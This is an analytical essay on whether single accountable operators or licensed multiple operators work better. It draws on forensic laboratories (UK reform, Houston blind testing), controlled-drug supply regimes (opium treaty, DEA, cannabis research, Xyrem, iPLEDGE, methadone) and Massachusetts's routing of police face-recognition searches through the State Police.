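The British government now wants to centralise forensics again. The Home Office's *From local to national* (2026), a white paper on police reform published in January, proposes a National Police Service for England and Wales. The new force would take charge of police forensics and have a legal mandate to provide them to every other force.

Each of the 43 local forces currently decides how to organise and fund its own forensic work. The Home Office estimates that this work employs 4,000 people in the police and costs about £550 million a year. It argues that splitting the work among 43 forces wastes money on administration, loses economies of scale and slows the spread of new techniques. It also expects a national service to standardise what forces receive and reduce delays. About 20,000 phones, computers and other devices were waiting for analysis.

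Most of these are arguments about efficiency. A national service could plausibly buy equipment more cheaply and send a phone from a busy region to a quiet one. It is less clear that it would make fewer mistakes, and the wrong results at Randox were not caused by having too many police forces. Backlogs also depend on the number of trained staff, so merging the 43 forces' queues will help only if some forces have staff or machines to spare.

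The plan wouldn't quite create a single accountable operator either. The National Police Service would make the decisions, but the Home Office wants it to work with the commercial market, so private laboratories could continue testing samples. This is closer to having one authoriser over several operators, and the contracts would have to specify who is responsible for a wrong result.

A bigger concern is independence, because the National Police Service would be a police force. It would eventually absorb counter-terrorism policing and the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime. A detective on a terrorism case and the scientist examining the suspect's phone could then work under the same commissioner. Koppl and many other critics of forensic science want to avoid this arrangement. The white paper promises an impartial forensic service and leaves the regulator's code in place.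 The National Police Service would also answer to the Home Secretary, who answers to Parliament, but a minister who wants more convictions is not an ideal check on a police laboratory.

The white paper is a plan, and the service can't bind the local forces until it has its legal mandate. The Home Office ordered a separate review, due in summer 2026, of how many forces there should be. The Home Office doesn't expect the national force to be ready to take over counter-terrorism policing until early in the next Parliament.

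### Houston tests itself

Houston had one of the most notorious police laboratories in the United States. In 2014, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a corporation set up by the city with its own board, took over the work. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, the introduction to a collection of articles on forensic science, describes how the center became an example for others. The center is still the main laboratory for the city's police, so it improved on its predecessor without a local rival.

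Its best-known reform is blind testing. Staff make up cases with known answers and mix them in with real ones. Examiners know that this happens but not which cases are tests. Laboratories can easily recognise ordinary proficiency tests and take special care over them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, cites a study of medical laboratories in which most got perfect scores on tests they knew about. The same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower when the tests were disguised.

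*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston prepares its blind test cases. A quality division separate from the examiners invents a suspect, an address and an offence. It takes a case number from the police system and submits the request under the name of a real officer who has agreed to help. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol level and packs it in the usual police kit. For a drugs case, it may use a real drug mixed with another powder, or a legal substance. For fingerprints, volunteers handle objects such as tools and cans, and their prints go into the local database under false names.

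Realistic test cases are hard to make. The law review article reports that toxicologists most often recognised a test because the handwriting was more legible than a police officer's. A fingerprint specialist spotted another because the prints on a crowbar implied an unnatural grip. Bullets fired into a water tank come out too clean, so staff once used a cow's liver instead. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners who correctly identify a test get a gift card, while those who mistake a real case for a test pay the director a dollar.

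The laboratory also had to stop examiners from talking directly to detectives, who might have revealed which cases were tests. Case managers now deal with the police. Toxicologists could once read the whole police file, but now they get only a bar-coded tube and the type of offence. This applies Koppl's masking within a single laboratory.

Between 2015 and 2018, the quality division submitted 973 blind tests. Examiners completed 901 and recognised 51. The law review article gives results for three departments up to the end of 2018:

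| Department | Blind cases completed | Unsatisfactory results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicology | 381 | 0 |
| Fingerprints | 141 | 0 |
| Firearms | 25 | 0 |

Zero errors in 381 cases is good evidence that the toxicologists' error rate was below about 0.8%, if the tests were typical of real work. The firearms figure is much weaker evidence. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) extended it to 51 cases by June 2021, still with no false match and no false exclusion. But a true error rate of 5% per case would produce no errors in 51 cases about 7% of the time.

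The examiners also avoided error partly by not giving a definite answer. They called 31% of comparisons inconclusive when the two items came from the same gun, and 74% when they came from different guns. The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound, and it deliberately made some of the items difficult. But an innocent gun owner would want the examiner to rule the gun out, and the examiners did that in only about a quarter of the comparisons between items from different guns.

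Undark also describes a 2025 analysis of the Houston data by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's director, Peter Stout. It found that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which suggests that examiners are more cautious when they know they are being watched. Other researchers dispute the finding, which rests on 11 examiners, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. Stout is cautious about applying it to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the country.

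The programme has continued to grow, and by September 2025 the quality division had submitted 4,078 blind cases, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025). The tests also helped confirm a manufacturing fault in products from Qiagen, a supplier to the center's DNA section. A rival laboratory that bought the same products could easily miss this kind of common-mode failure, but a sample with a known answer can reveal it.

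Blind testing hasn't solved the capacity problem. In January 2026, the Houston Forensic Science Center reported that toxicology drug cases were taking about 280 days on average and that the firearms backlog had grown over the previous year. In March, its managers asked the board to approve contracts with two outside laboratories, one for toxicology and one for DNA. Houston can keep its queues from getting worse partly because other laboratories are legally allowed to do the same work.

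### Is centralisation to blame?

A dishonest chemist can handle only a limited number of samples, however many laboratories the area has. So the number of cases that Dookhan damaged reflects her own workload and how long managers took to stop her, more than the size of the laboratory. Centralisation matters more when a fault affects the whole laboratory. In 2018, the Massachusetts court dismissed every case that depended on a drug test done in Amherst from 2009 until Farak's arrest, including tests by her colleagues, because it couldn't trust the laboratory as a whole. In Washington, the DNA and chemistry staff likewise lost their accreditation because of the managers' conduct.

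The faults lasted because supervision was weak. In Boston and Colorado, colleagues had warned of problems years before anyone acted. The table lists the checks that would probably have worked sooner.

| Fault | Another laboratory repeats some tests | Blind samples | An outsider reviews the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dookhan reported drugs without testing | Yes, when her guess was wrong | Yes, if some samples were harmless | Yes, her output was implausible |
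| Farak took drugs from evidence | Only if both laboratories weighed it | Only if someone checked the weight afterwards | Possibly, from gaps in the stock |
| Woods deleted data | Often not, as her final answer could be right | Only if the testers read the raw data | Yes, an intern found it this way |
| Washington's managers hid a wrong match | Yes, outside experts found it this way | Possibly | Only if managers couldn't alter the records |
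| Randox staff altered quality checks | Yes, where the result was wrong | Yes, where the result was wrong | Yes, if the original data survived |

Blind samples would have been especially likely to expose Dookhan. Houston aims to make 5% of its cases blind tests. At that rate, a chemist who reported 500 samples a month would receive 25 tests. If five of those contained only harmless powder, a chemist who identified drugs by sight would have five chances a month to report a drug that wasn't there. Staff from the Colorado laboratory visited Houston in early 2025 to learn how the programme worked.

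No check in the table catches everything, and none requires several licensed operators. A sole operator could run blind tests, hand its records to an auditor and pay an outside laboratory to repeat a random sample of its work. But it can't easily protect those checks from its own director. Houston's quality division is separate from the examiners, but it reports to the laboratory's management, and in Washington the managers were the problem. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body to which Houston discloses its failings, is a partial safeguard. In 2025, for example, Houston reported to the commission that it had dismissed a crime scene investigator who had added notes to a file afterwards and then denied it.

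Blind tests may be easier to run under one operator. According to the law review article, an outside tester has to imitate the habits of each police force and keep up as they change. In a Dutch police laboratory, examiners recognised three of 21 disguised tests because each of the three combined cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual there. An auditor of five licensed AI operators would need five sets of convincing false customers, although it could compare how the five responded.

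Repeating a test, however, is much easier with software than with blood, because a second operator can scan an exact copy of a bank's program without using up the original. Koppl's random duplicates would therefore be cheap, but each duplicate scan would also create another list of the bank's flaws that someone could steal.

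## What has the supply of controlled substances shown?

The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) requires something close to a monopoly for opium, cannabis and coca, whereas most crime laboratories became monopolies through habit and convenience. Any of the treaty's 186 parties that lets farmers produce opium must put a government agency between the farmers and the market. This is probably the clearest mandate of its kind in law.

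### What Article 23 requires

Under Article 23, the agency chooses the plots where opium poppies may grow, licenses the farmers and specifies on each licence how much land it covers. Farmers must deliver their entire crop to the agency, which must buy it and take physical possession within four months of the harvest. Only the agency may import, export or trade wholesale in opium, and only the agency and drug manufacturers may store it. One agency must do all of this if the country's constitution permits it. Article 28 applies the same rules to cannabis, and Article 26 applies most of them to coca leaf.

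The treaty's drafters wanted a state buyer because countries had tried licensing private traders to buy the crops, and large quantities had leaked into the illegal market. This explanation comes from the UN's commentary on the treaty, as recounted in the US Justice Department's *Licensing Marijuana Cultivation in Compliance with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2018). The commentary also recommends paying farmers promptly and well, so that they have less reason to sell to smugglers. One early draft would have let a licensed scientific institute grow small amounts of cannabis for research under close state supervision, but the drafters dropped that idea and gave cannabis the same regime as opium.

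Elsewhere, the treaty allows private companies to manufacture and distribute drugs under licence. Manufacturers, traders, scientists and hospitals must record every acquisition and disposal and keep the records for at least two years. So the drafters reserved the monopoly for the step at which many small farmers hand over a product that is easy to hide, and relied on licences and records once the drug reached a factory.

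Farmers can keep some opium back before delivering it to a state buyer, so India sets a minimum yield that they must deliver to keep their licences. Turkey instead changed the product. Since 1974 its farmers have had to leave the poppy pods uncut, so that no opium oozes out, and sell the dried plants, known as poppy straw, to a state board. In Tasmania, private companies buy the straw from licensed growers. Straw is bulky and takes a factory to process efficiently, so smugglers have much less use for it. The treaty requires only adequate controls on straw, not a state monopoly. This suggests that the form of the product matters at least as much as the number of buyers.

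Some countries follow Article 23 for cannabis and others don't. Czech growers must sell to a state institute, and in 2017 the only authorised grower in Italy was the army. But US State Department lawyers named Australia, Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom as countries where private growers distribute the crop themselves. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaty, noted in 2014 that many national programmes did not meet the treaty's requirements. The Board has no duty to object to every breach, and the Justice Department's lawyers did not regard its views as binding.

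### Many sellers and one database

The United States uses licensing for most medicines. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors, who may then trade with one another. Manufacturers and distributors report their sales of the most dangerous drugs, including opioid painkillers, to a DEA database called ARCOS. Pharmacies keep their own records of what they dispense. This is the closest equivalent in drug law to a system of licensed operators with a shared log.

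The log was very complete. After *The Washington Post* and a West Virginia newspaper company went to court for the data, the public learned in 2019 that companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. A congressional committee had already found that distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills over roughly ten years to pharmacies in Williamson, a West Virginia town of about 2,900 people. That is nearly two pills a day for every resident.

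The DEA had these figures while the pills were being shipped. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the agency had responded slowly to the opioid crisis and had made poor use of its data and its strongest powers. Distributors must also report suspicious orders, but the DEA's national database of those reports included only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Many of the others had sent their reports to local DEA offices, which didn't pass them on.

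Distributors couldn't read the log either, so a pharmacy could split its orders among several of them without looking suspicious to any one of them. In 2018 the DEA began to show distributors how many others supplied a given customer, and Congress then made it share the quantities too. The three largest distributors and the drug company Johnson & Johnson completed a $26 billion settlement in 2022, which also requires the distributors to pool their data in an independent clearing house.

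Better access would not have been enough, because some distributors ignored what their own records showed. McKesson, one of the three, agreed in 2017 to pay $150 million over its failure to report suspicious orders.

A single distributor might not have been easier to control. One important decision about supply already belonged to a single body, the DEA, which sets an annual limit on how much of each drug manufacturers may produce. Between 2002 and 2013, the DEA raised the limit for oxycodone by more than 400%, even though it had the best records in the country.

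### One farm for research cannabis

From 1968 until 2021, American scientists who wanted to study cannabis had only one lawful source, a research centre at the University of Mississippi. The DEA licensed the centre. The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a federal research body, paid for the growing and helped decide which scientists could have the crop. The university grew, stored and shipped it.

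The Justice Department concluded in 2018 that this arrangement broke Article 23 of the treaty in three ways. Two agencies shared work that belonged to one, neither took physical possession of the crop, and no agency had a monopoly on wholesale trade. NIDA's contract specified that the university was not acting as the government's agent. The United States had restricted supply to one farm for fifty years without creating the public operator that the treaty requires.

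Scientists complained of mould, old samples, low potency and a narrow choice of products from the farm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Enforcement Administration Set to Increase Registered Marijuana Manufacturers for Research Purposes* (2021). NIDA could store cannabis for up to ten years before shipping it. The agency pointed out that there was no accepted standard for mould.

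*Compromised External Validity* (Vergara, Bidwell and colleagues, 2017) compared the federal cannabis with 2,980 samples from legal sellers in four cities. THC, the main intoxicating compound, averaged 5% in the federal varieties and 19% in Seattle's. Across the four cities, federal THC levels were 27% to 35% of local levels. The federal cannabis also had 11 to 23 times as much of a compound that forms as THC breaks down, which is consistent with long storage. Different laboratories tested the two sets with different equipment, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the equipment alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A later genetic study, *Comparative Genetic Structure of Cannabis sativa*, found that two federal samples seemed to come from one strain or two close relatives.

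When researchers all have to get their cannabis from one farm, weak cannabis can mislead them all in the same way, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If it skews a study of how the drug affects driving, for example, a second team that repeats the experiment will probably get the same misleading result.

Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to become a second grower. *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Howard, 2013), a federal appeals court ruling, recounts that an administrative judge held nine days of hearings and recommended approval in 2007. The judge saw little risk that Craker's crop would reach the illegal market, and thought the existing supply was inadequate because NIDA had refused cannabis to some researchers whom other agencies had approved. The DEA rejected the recommendation in 2009.

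The DEA accepted that Craker would keep the crop secure, but objected that more growers would mean more surplus and so a greater risk of diversion to illegal use. It added that NIDA already held over 1,000 kilograms of cannabis, more than ninety times what Craker proposed to grow, and had turned researchers away because their projects lacked scientific merit. The law allows as many manufacturers as are needed for an adequate supply under "adequately competitive conditions". Craker argued that a monopoly can't be competitive. The DEA replied that researchers got the cannabis free or at cost, and that anyone could bid for NIDA's contract every five years.

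The court upheld the refusal in 2013, twelve years after the application. It didn't rule on quality, because Craker had dropped that complaint on appeal. The dispute shows that a large stock of cannabis is poor evidence of good access, because researchers whom NIDA turned away had no other lawful supplier.

The DEA announced in 2016 that it would license more growers and received 33 applications, but it approved nobody for years. *Craker v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (Kayatta, 2022) explains that the Justice Department's 2018 opinion had also found the new policy unlawful, but applicants didn't know the opinion existed. They saw it only in April 2020, after one of them had sued. Meanwhile, the DEA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had cited a lack of research as a major reason to keep cannabis in the strictest legal category.

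A December 2020 rule allowed more growers. In May 2021 the DEA (2021) sent draft agreements to several applicants, when more than 575 licensed researchers still depended on Mississippi. Two companies soon harvested the first rival crops, as Marijuana Moment's *Federal Marijuana Monopoly Finally Ends As Two Companies Harvest Cannabis* reported. The rule also brought the country closer to complying with Article 23, since the DEA must now buy every grower's crop, although the cannabis can stay in storage on the grower's land if the DEA controls access.

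Medical cannabis has since moved much further towards licensing. *Nearly 7,000 Marijuana Businesses Have Applied For Federal Protections* (Angell, 2026) describes the rush to register after the government partly relaxed the drug's legal status. By the end of October 2026, the DEA had registered more than 900 dispensaries in seven states, according to *Uncle Sam Just Signed Off on 900 Medical Marijuana Dispensaries* (Hasse, 2026).

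### One pharmacy for Xyrem

The safety case for a single supplier was stronger for Xyrem, a medicine for narcolepsy, which causes sudden sleep and, in many patients, sudden muscle weakness. Xyrem's active ingredient, sodium oxybate, is a form of GHB, which some criminals have used to sedate victims before raping them. An overdose can stop a person's breathing.

The FDA approved Xyrem in July 2002 with a restricted distribution programme, under which one central pharmacy dispensed it to the whole country. The pharmacy checked the doctor's credentials and searched its database for other prescriptions for the same patient. A pharmacist then explained the risks by telephone, and a courier delivered the drug in exchange for a signature.

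Diversion of Xyrem seems to have been very rare. Wang, Swick and colleagues (2009) counted five reported incidents among about 600,000 bottles, and ten cases of abuse among about 26,000 patients. It is hard to find a better record for any drug that people also buy illegally, but the count would miss unreported thefts, and some of the researchers worked for Jazz Pharmaceuticals, Xyrem's owner. The study also had no comparison group of patients who got the drug from ordinary pharmacies, so the figures can't show how much the single pharmacy contributed.

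When the FDA approved an updated programme in 2015, it told Jazz that it did not accept that safety required a single pharmacy, and that it was worried about the burden on patients. In 2017 it approved a separate programme for generic versions. This programme could use several pharmacies, but before dispensing, they would have to telephone Jazz's programme to check that the patient wasn't already getting the drug there.

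Jazz also held patents on the distribution system. A federal appeals court agreed in 2018 that claims in several of them were obvious, partly because the FDA had put documents describing the system online before a public meeting in 2001. Another patent, on a computer system for controlling prescriptions, stayed on the FDA's list of drug patents. The listing gave Jazz an advantage, because when a competitor challenges a listed patent and the owner sues promptly, the FDA must usually wait up to 30 months before giving the competitor's drug final approval.

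The competitor was Avadel, which had developed a version that patients take once at bedtime, whereas Xyrem patients have to wake in the night for a second dose. The FDA tentatively approved Avadel's drug in July 2022 but could not let it onto the market during the patent dispute. In *Jazz v. Avadel*, decided on 24 February 2023, the appeals court ordered Jazz to have the patent removed from the list. The court held that the patent covered a system, and only patents on a drug or a method of using it belong on the list. The FDA gave final approval on 1 May.

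Patients therefore waited more than nine months for a drug that the FDA had judged safe and effective. Jazz sold over $1.6 billion of Xyrem in 2019, so it benefited from even a short delay to a competitor. A safety rule had given a company something to patent, which is one route to capture. A public body that designs a mandatory system could prevent this by requiring the operator to license the design to everyone.

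### When the only system goes down

Isotretinoin clears severe acne but causes serious birth defects. Since March 2006, every American patient, prescriber and pharmacy using it has had to join a programme called iPLEDGE. Patients who could become pregnant take a monthly pregnancy test and then have seven days to collect the drug. The pharmacist can't hand it over until iPLEDGE authorises the prescription.

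Several manufacturers make isotretinoin and thousands of pharmacies dispense it, so iPLEDGE is not a single operator. It is much closer to the licensed alternative, with one log that everyone must consult before each use.

On 13 December 2021 the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new website. Doctors, pharmacists and patients were locked out of their accounts, and people who phoned for help waited for hours. Because pharmacists couldn't get authorisations, patients who had met all the requirements went without the drug. Those whose seven-day window ran out needed another pregnancy test, and some who missed their first window had to wait 19 days before they could take the test. The FDA was still announcing repairs in mid-January.

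Something similar had happened a month earlier with clozapine, an antipsychotic that often works when others have failed. It can destroy a patient's white blood cells, so prescribers had to send blood results to a central programme before a pharmacy could dispense it. When that programme changed systems on 15 November 2021, users again struggled to get through. Stopping clozapine suddenly can bring back psychosis, and within days the FDA told pharmacists that they could dispense it without authorisation. The FDA gave no such general permission for isotretinoin, presumably because a single pregnancy can do permanent harm.

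It is unclear whether the programmes made patients safer, which makes their failures harder to excuse. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) studied patients of a large Californian health provider before and after iPLEDGE began. The drug reached a fetus in 3.11 of every 1,000 courses under the previous programme, which relied on stickers that doctors attached to prescriptions, and in 2.67 under iPLEDGE. That difference could easily be chance, but the study included only 29 such pregnancies, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. In November 2023 the FDA told the manufacturers to abolish the 19-day wait and let patients test at home.

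The FDA removed clozapine's programme entirely on 13 June 2025, though it still recommends blood tests. In November 2024, outside advisers to the agency had voted 14 to 1 that the programme's requirements were unnecessary for safe use. By then, doctors knew the risk well, and the paperwork discouraged some from prescribing a drug that many patients badly needed.

### Methadone clinics

Methadone is an opioid that doctors use to treat addiction to heroin, fentanyl and other opioids. Any American pharmacy can supply it for pain, but only specially certified clinics can dispense it for addiction. There are about 2,000 of these clinics, but a patient with only one within an hour's drive is almost as dependent on it as they would be on a single national provider.

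Before 2020, new patients had to visit almost every day to swallow their dose under supervision. They could gradually earn more take-home doses through good behaviour, but a month's supply took two years. Joudrey and colleagues (2019) found that the drive to a clinic in five states averaged 37 minutes, compared with 16 minutes to a federally funded health centre. A patient with a job or a small child might have to make that drive six times a week.

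Supervision made sense because methadone stays in the body for a long time, and a dose that a regular patient tolerates can kill someone else. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, methadone accounted for about 2% of opioid painkiller prescriptions in 2009 but nearly a third of deaths from prescription painkillers. Much of the methadone behind those deaths came through ordinary pharmacies, which suggests that the clinics prevented some diversion.

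The pandemic tested how much supervision methadone patients needed. In March 2020 the government let clinics give stable patients 28 days of take-home doses and less stable ones 14. Jones, Compton and colleagues (2022) found that methadone was involved in 4.5% of overdose deaths in January 2019 and 3.2% in August 2021. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the change was safe, because fentanyl deaths were rising so quickly that methadone's share could fall even if methadone deaths did not. Deaths involving methadone rose from about 2,700 in 2019 to about 3,500 in 2020.

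Evidence from individual patients is more useful. Gomes and colleagues (2022) followed about 21,000 people in Ontario, where the rules had also changed. Among those who had been collecting methadone daily, patients who began taking doses home had 6.9 overdoses per 100 people a year, compared with 9.5 for those who didn't. Patients who took doses home were also more likely to stay in treatment. Doctors probably gave take-home doses to the patients they trusted most, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. But the researchers found no sign of the harm that the old rules were meant to prevent.

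In 2024 the US government made the change permanent. A clinic can now let a patient take home up to seven days of doses in the first two weeks and up to 28 days after a month. The government kept the rule that only certified clinics may dispense methadone for addiction, so the studies are much better evidence about daily supervision than about the clinics' exclusive role.

### Which goals needed one channel?

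The case for a single channel is strongest for preventing diversion. Xyrem's record is excellent, and the treaty's drafters had seen private opium traders fail. But the DEA admitted that a second cannabis grower could keep a crop secure, and Tasmania manages with private buyers. A single channel seems most useful where the product is easy to steal and valuable in small amounts. This is true of raw opium and GHB, and largely true of a list of unpatched software flaws.

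The evidence that central authorisation makes use safer is much weaker. The isotretinoin and clozapine programmes were meant to make doctors and patients behave carefully, but central authorisation added little measurable benefit. Safe use depended mainly on blood tests, contraception and advice, which any competent clinic can provide.

A single central record is clearly useful, but several suppliers can share one. Until 2015, each manufacturer of clozapine ran its own patient registry, and for years they jointly kept a master list of patients whose white blood cell counts had fallen dangerously low on the drug. The list served as a shared record of refusals, so a patient barred by one company's registry could not simply switch to another brand.

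The controls restricted access in different ways. Cannabis researchers waited years for a second supplier, and narcolepsy patients waited months for a better drug. Methadone patients had to travel daily for their doses. Isotretinoin patients lost access to their medicine overnight, even though there were thousands of pharmacies, because each pharmacy needed approval through the same website. A shared log that must approve every use can therefore fail in the same way as a sole operator. The FDA's bypass for clozapine limited the damage, but regulators improvised it after the system had broken. An operator or log that people depend on needs a bypass rule written in advance, specifying which users may continue during a failure and how suppliers should record what they do until the system returns.

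## What happened when police face recognition was routed through one agency?

In December 2020, Massachusetts passed a police reform law that routes face searches through three public bodies. Every search listed in the state's annual reports went to one of them, the State Police. Face recognition is an AI capability with legitimate uses and obvious abuses, so the arrangement is probably the closest existing example in law of a single accountable operator for AI.

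### How a search works

The same law set up the Special Commission to Evaluate Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology in the Commonwealth, whose *Final Report* (2022) explains the steps of a search. Suppose a shop camera films someone stealing a watch. A detective picks a frame that shows the thief's face and sends it to whoever runs the software. The software turns the face into a faceprint, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the faceprints of known people in a gallery, such as the state's driving licence photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the operator has set a threshold of 80 out of 100, the software returns everyone who scores at least 80, which may be nobody or several people. An examiner looks at the photos and decides whether any is a likely match. If one is, the detective gets a name, and should look for other evidence before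 arresting anyone.

Errors can enter at each step. *Recommendations on Massachusetts Face Recognition Legislative Reforms*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, lists bad lighting, awkward angles, low resolution and thresholds that let through too many candidates as causes. If the thief isn't in the gallery, the software may still return a stranger who looks similar. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that most algorithms were less accurate for some groups. When the algorithms compared two photos, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. The best algorithms for searching a whole gallery showed no detectable difference, but critics pointed out that the tests used mugshots and visa photos, which are much clearer than shop footage.

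Face recognition is open to misuse because anyone who can submit a photo can learn a stranger's name. In 2015, Baltimore police scanned crowds protesting about Freddie Gray's death in custody to find people with outstanding warrants for any offence.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young children in 2020 after a wrong face recognition match, and he told the commission about its effects. Detectives had sent an image of a watch thief to the Michigan State Police, whose examiner returned Williams's licence photo with a warning that it was only a lead. The detectives then showed his photo in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. Having a central police unit run the search did not protect Williams from what the detectives did with the result. A warrant probably wouldn't have helped either, because the police had good reason to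 think the man in the video was a thief.

### The Massachusetts rules

Before the law, local forces chose their own tools. When the Special Commission surveyed police and prosecutors in 2021, twenty agencies said they used face recognition or had used it before. Some had used Clearview AI, which compares faces with photos from the web, and some had used a police intelligence centre in Rhode Island. Of the fourteen agencies that answered further questions, only the State Police had standards for using the technology. Most of the others relied on whoever ran the search to judge the image and the match.

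*Section 220*, a Massachusetts law, took effect in July 2021. A police force that wants a face recognition search must send a written request to the Registry of Motor Vehicles, the State Police or the FBI. It normally needs a court order, for which it must give specific facts showing that the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation or would reduce a substantial risk of harm. This is a lower standard than the probable cause required for a search warrant. Police don't need an order to identify a dead person or in an emergency that threatens substantial harm.

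Forces must document every search, including who asked for it, when and why, which database the operator searched and how many matches were found. They send these records every three months to the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security, the state department that oversees the State Police. The Executive Office must publish them every year by 1 September, with totals for each force.

The law allows three operators, but the registry told the commission that it passes requests about unrelated crimes to the State Police, and the State Police sent no requests to the FBI in the first three years of reports. The registry holds the software and a gallery of nearly six million photos, a judge authorises most searches, and the State Police carry them out. The registry also checks nearly 6,000 new photos a day against the gallery to catch licence fraud, so police requests are a tiny part of the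 system's work.

### What the records show

The table uses the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022) and the next two annual reports, *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2023) and *Facial Recognition Annual Report 2024* (2024).

| Period | Requests | With a court order | Without a court order | Potential matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
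| September 2021 to September 2022 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| September 2022 to September 2023 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 45 | 37 | 8 | 14 |

Two requests from September 2023 appear in both of the later reports, so the true total is 65. That is very few, given that two agencies in the commission's survey had each reported at least 51 searches of their own. The law may have discouraged searches or led police to run some of them elsewhere. The later rise to 45 could mean either that police were searching more or that more of them were obeying the law.

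The list is short enough to check line by line, and a few entries look odd. In June 2023 the State Police ran an emergency search in a case of identity fraud and bad cheques, though it is hard to see who was in danger. In January 2024 they ran a search for a local detective without a court order and gave the reason as "Fraudulent License". The law exempts State Police work on issuing licences, which may explain the lack of an order. But the report's text counts only 37 searches under court orders and seven in urgent circumstances, which omits this one from the total of 45. The law also requires a written request for every search, but the 2024 table records none for eight of them.

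The State Police seem to have run every search that forces requested in those three years. A judge had already approved most of the requests, so few refusals would be expected. Even so, the fraud "emergency" suggests that the central unit did little screening of its own.

The reports also don't show whether a potential match turned out to be the right person, so an auditor can't work out how often the unit is wrong.

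Publication of the reports has been slow. In October 2021 the commission asked the Executive Office for more information than its first report had contained, and had received no reply by the end of the year. The 2024 report reached the state Senate's files only in May 2025, according to the legislature's entry for the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition FY24 Annual Report* (2025). In June 2026 the Executive Office's reports page still listed only the 2023 edition.

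### The commission's proposal

In March 2022, the commission recommended going further. One operations group within the State Police would receive all requests, run the searches and keep the records, and only the State Police could ask the FBI for a search. The commission expected this to make searches more consistent, improve training and make the police easier to hold to account. One member, the law professor Maurice Dyson, argued that auditing a single agency would be simpler.

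Most of the other recommendations would apply just as well to several operators. Police would need a warrant based on probable cause that the person in the image had committed a felony. They could search without a warrant to identify a dead person or when someone was in immediate danger, but in an emergency they would have to file a sworn statement with a court within 48 hours. Prosecutors would have to tell defendants if police had identified them using face recognition. Courts would exclude the results of unlawful searches.

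Fifteen members, including the State Police's representative, voted for the report. Two police chiefs, a district attorney and a professor voted against it. The two abstainers were the head of the registry, which holds the photos, and the delegate of the Executive Office, which collects the records.

The objections that CommonWealth Beacon reported concerned the warrant requirement and the felony limit, not the use of one central unit. William Brooks, the police chief in Norwood, compared a match to an anonymous tip, which gives detectives a lead but proves nothing. He thought requiring a warrant to run a photo through a database was excessive, and said that searches often help with lesser crimes, such as the theft of a phone from a porch. Michael O'Keefe, the district attorney for Cape Cod and the islands, also argued that the felony limit would deprive police of help with significant crimes.

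The records support part of this. Of the 37 court-ordered requests in the 2024 report, 25 concerned theft, burglary or fraud, while two concerned homicide and one rape. One was for shoplifting, which might well not qualify under a felony limit. The comparison with a tip is less convincing. Someone who phones in a tip usually has some reason to suspect the person they name, but the software picks whoever looks most like the thief among six million people, so it is prone to finding innocent lookalikes. O'Keefe and the professor, John Woodward, also noted that New York police had run 22,069 searches in three years with no reported false arrests. But defendants rarely learn that police used face recognition, so few could report that it led to a false arrest.

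The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group with a seat on the commission, supported the recommendations, including the central unit. It had told the commission that scattered use makes oversight almost impossible.

The legislature hasn't enacted the special commission's recommendations. A bill to do so, *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (Massachusetts General Court, 2024), went to the House Ways and Means Committee in February 2024 and lapsed when the session ended. Its successor, H1946, became H4640 in October 2025, when the Judiciary Committee endorsed a new draft and sent it to Ways and Means. It was still there in August 2026, according to the General Court's record. If it doesn't pass before the next legislature meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

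### Ways around the operator

The current law leaves several gaps. It defines a face search as an attempt to identify an unknown person from a still image, so it doesn't cover video searches. The Executive Office explained in its first report that one 2021 request to the State Police didn't count as a search because the police already knew who was in the photo. Police may also accept face recognition evidence from somebody else, as long as no public official knowingly asked for it or helped obtain it in breach of the rules. Section 220 itself sets no penalty for a detective who uses Clearview anyway, and the annual reports wouldn't show it because they list only what passed through the State Police.

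The clearest evidence of evasion comes from cities in other states. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in Austin and San Francisco, two cities that had banned their officers from using face recognition, had asked other forces to run searches for them. Austin's police received at least 13 results this way, and San Francisco's made at least five requests.

New Orleans is closer to the Massachusetts case because it also had a central channel. Under a 2022 ordinance, police had to send images to a state-run centre, where two examiners had to agree on any match. The same newspaper reported in 2025 that officers had instead been getting live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The resulting arrests didn't appear in the department's mandatory reports to the city council. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025.

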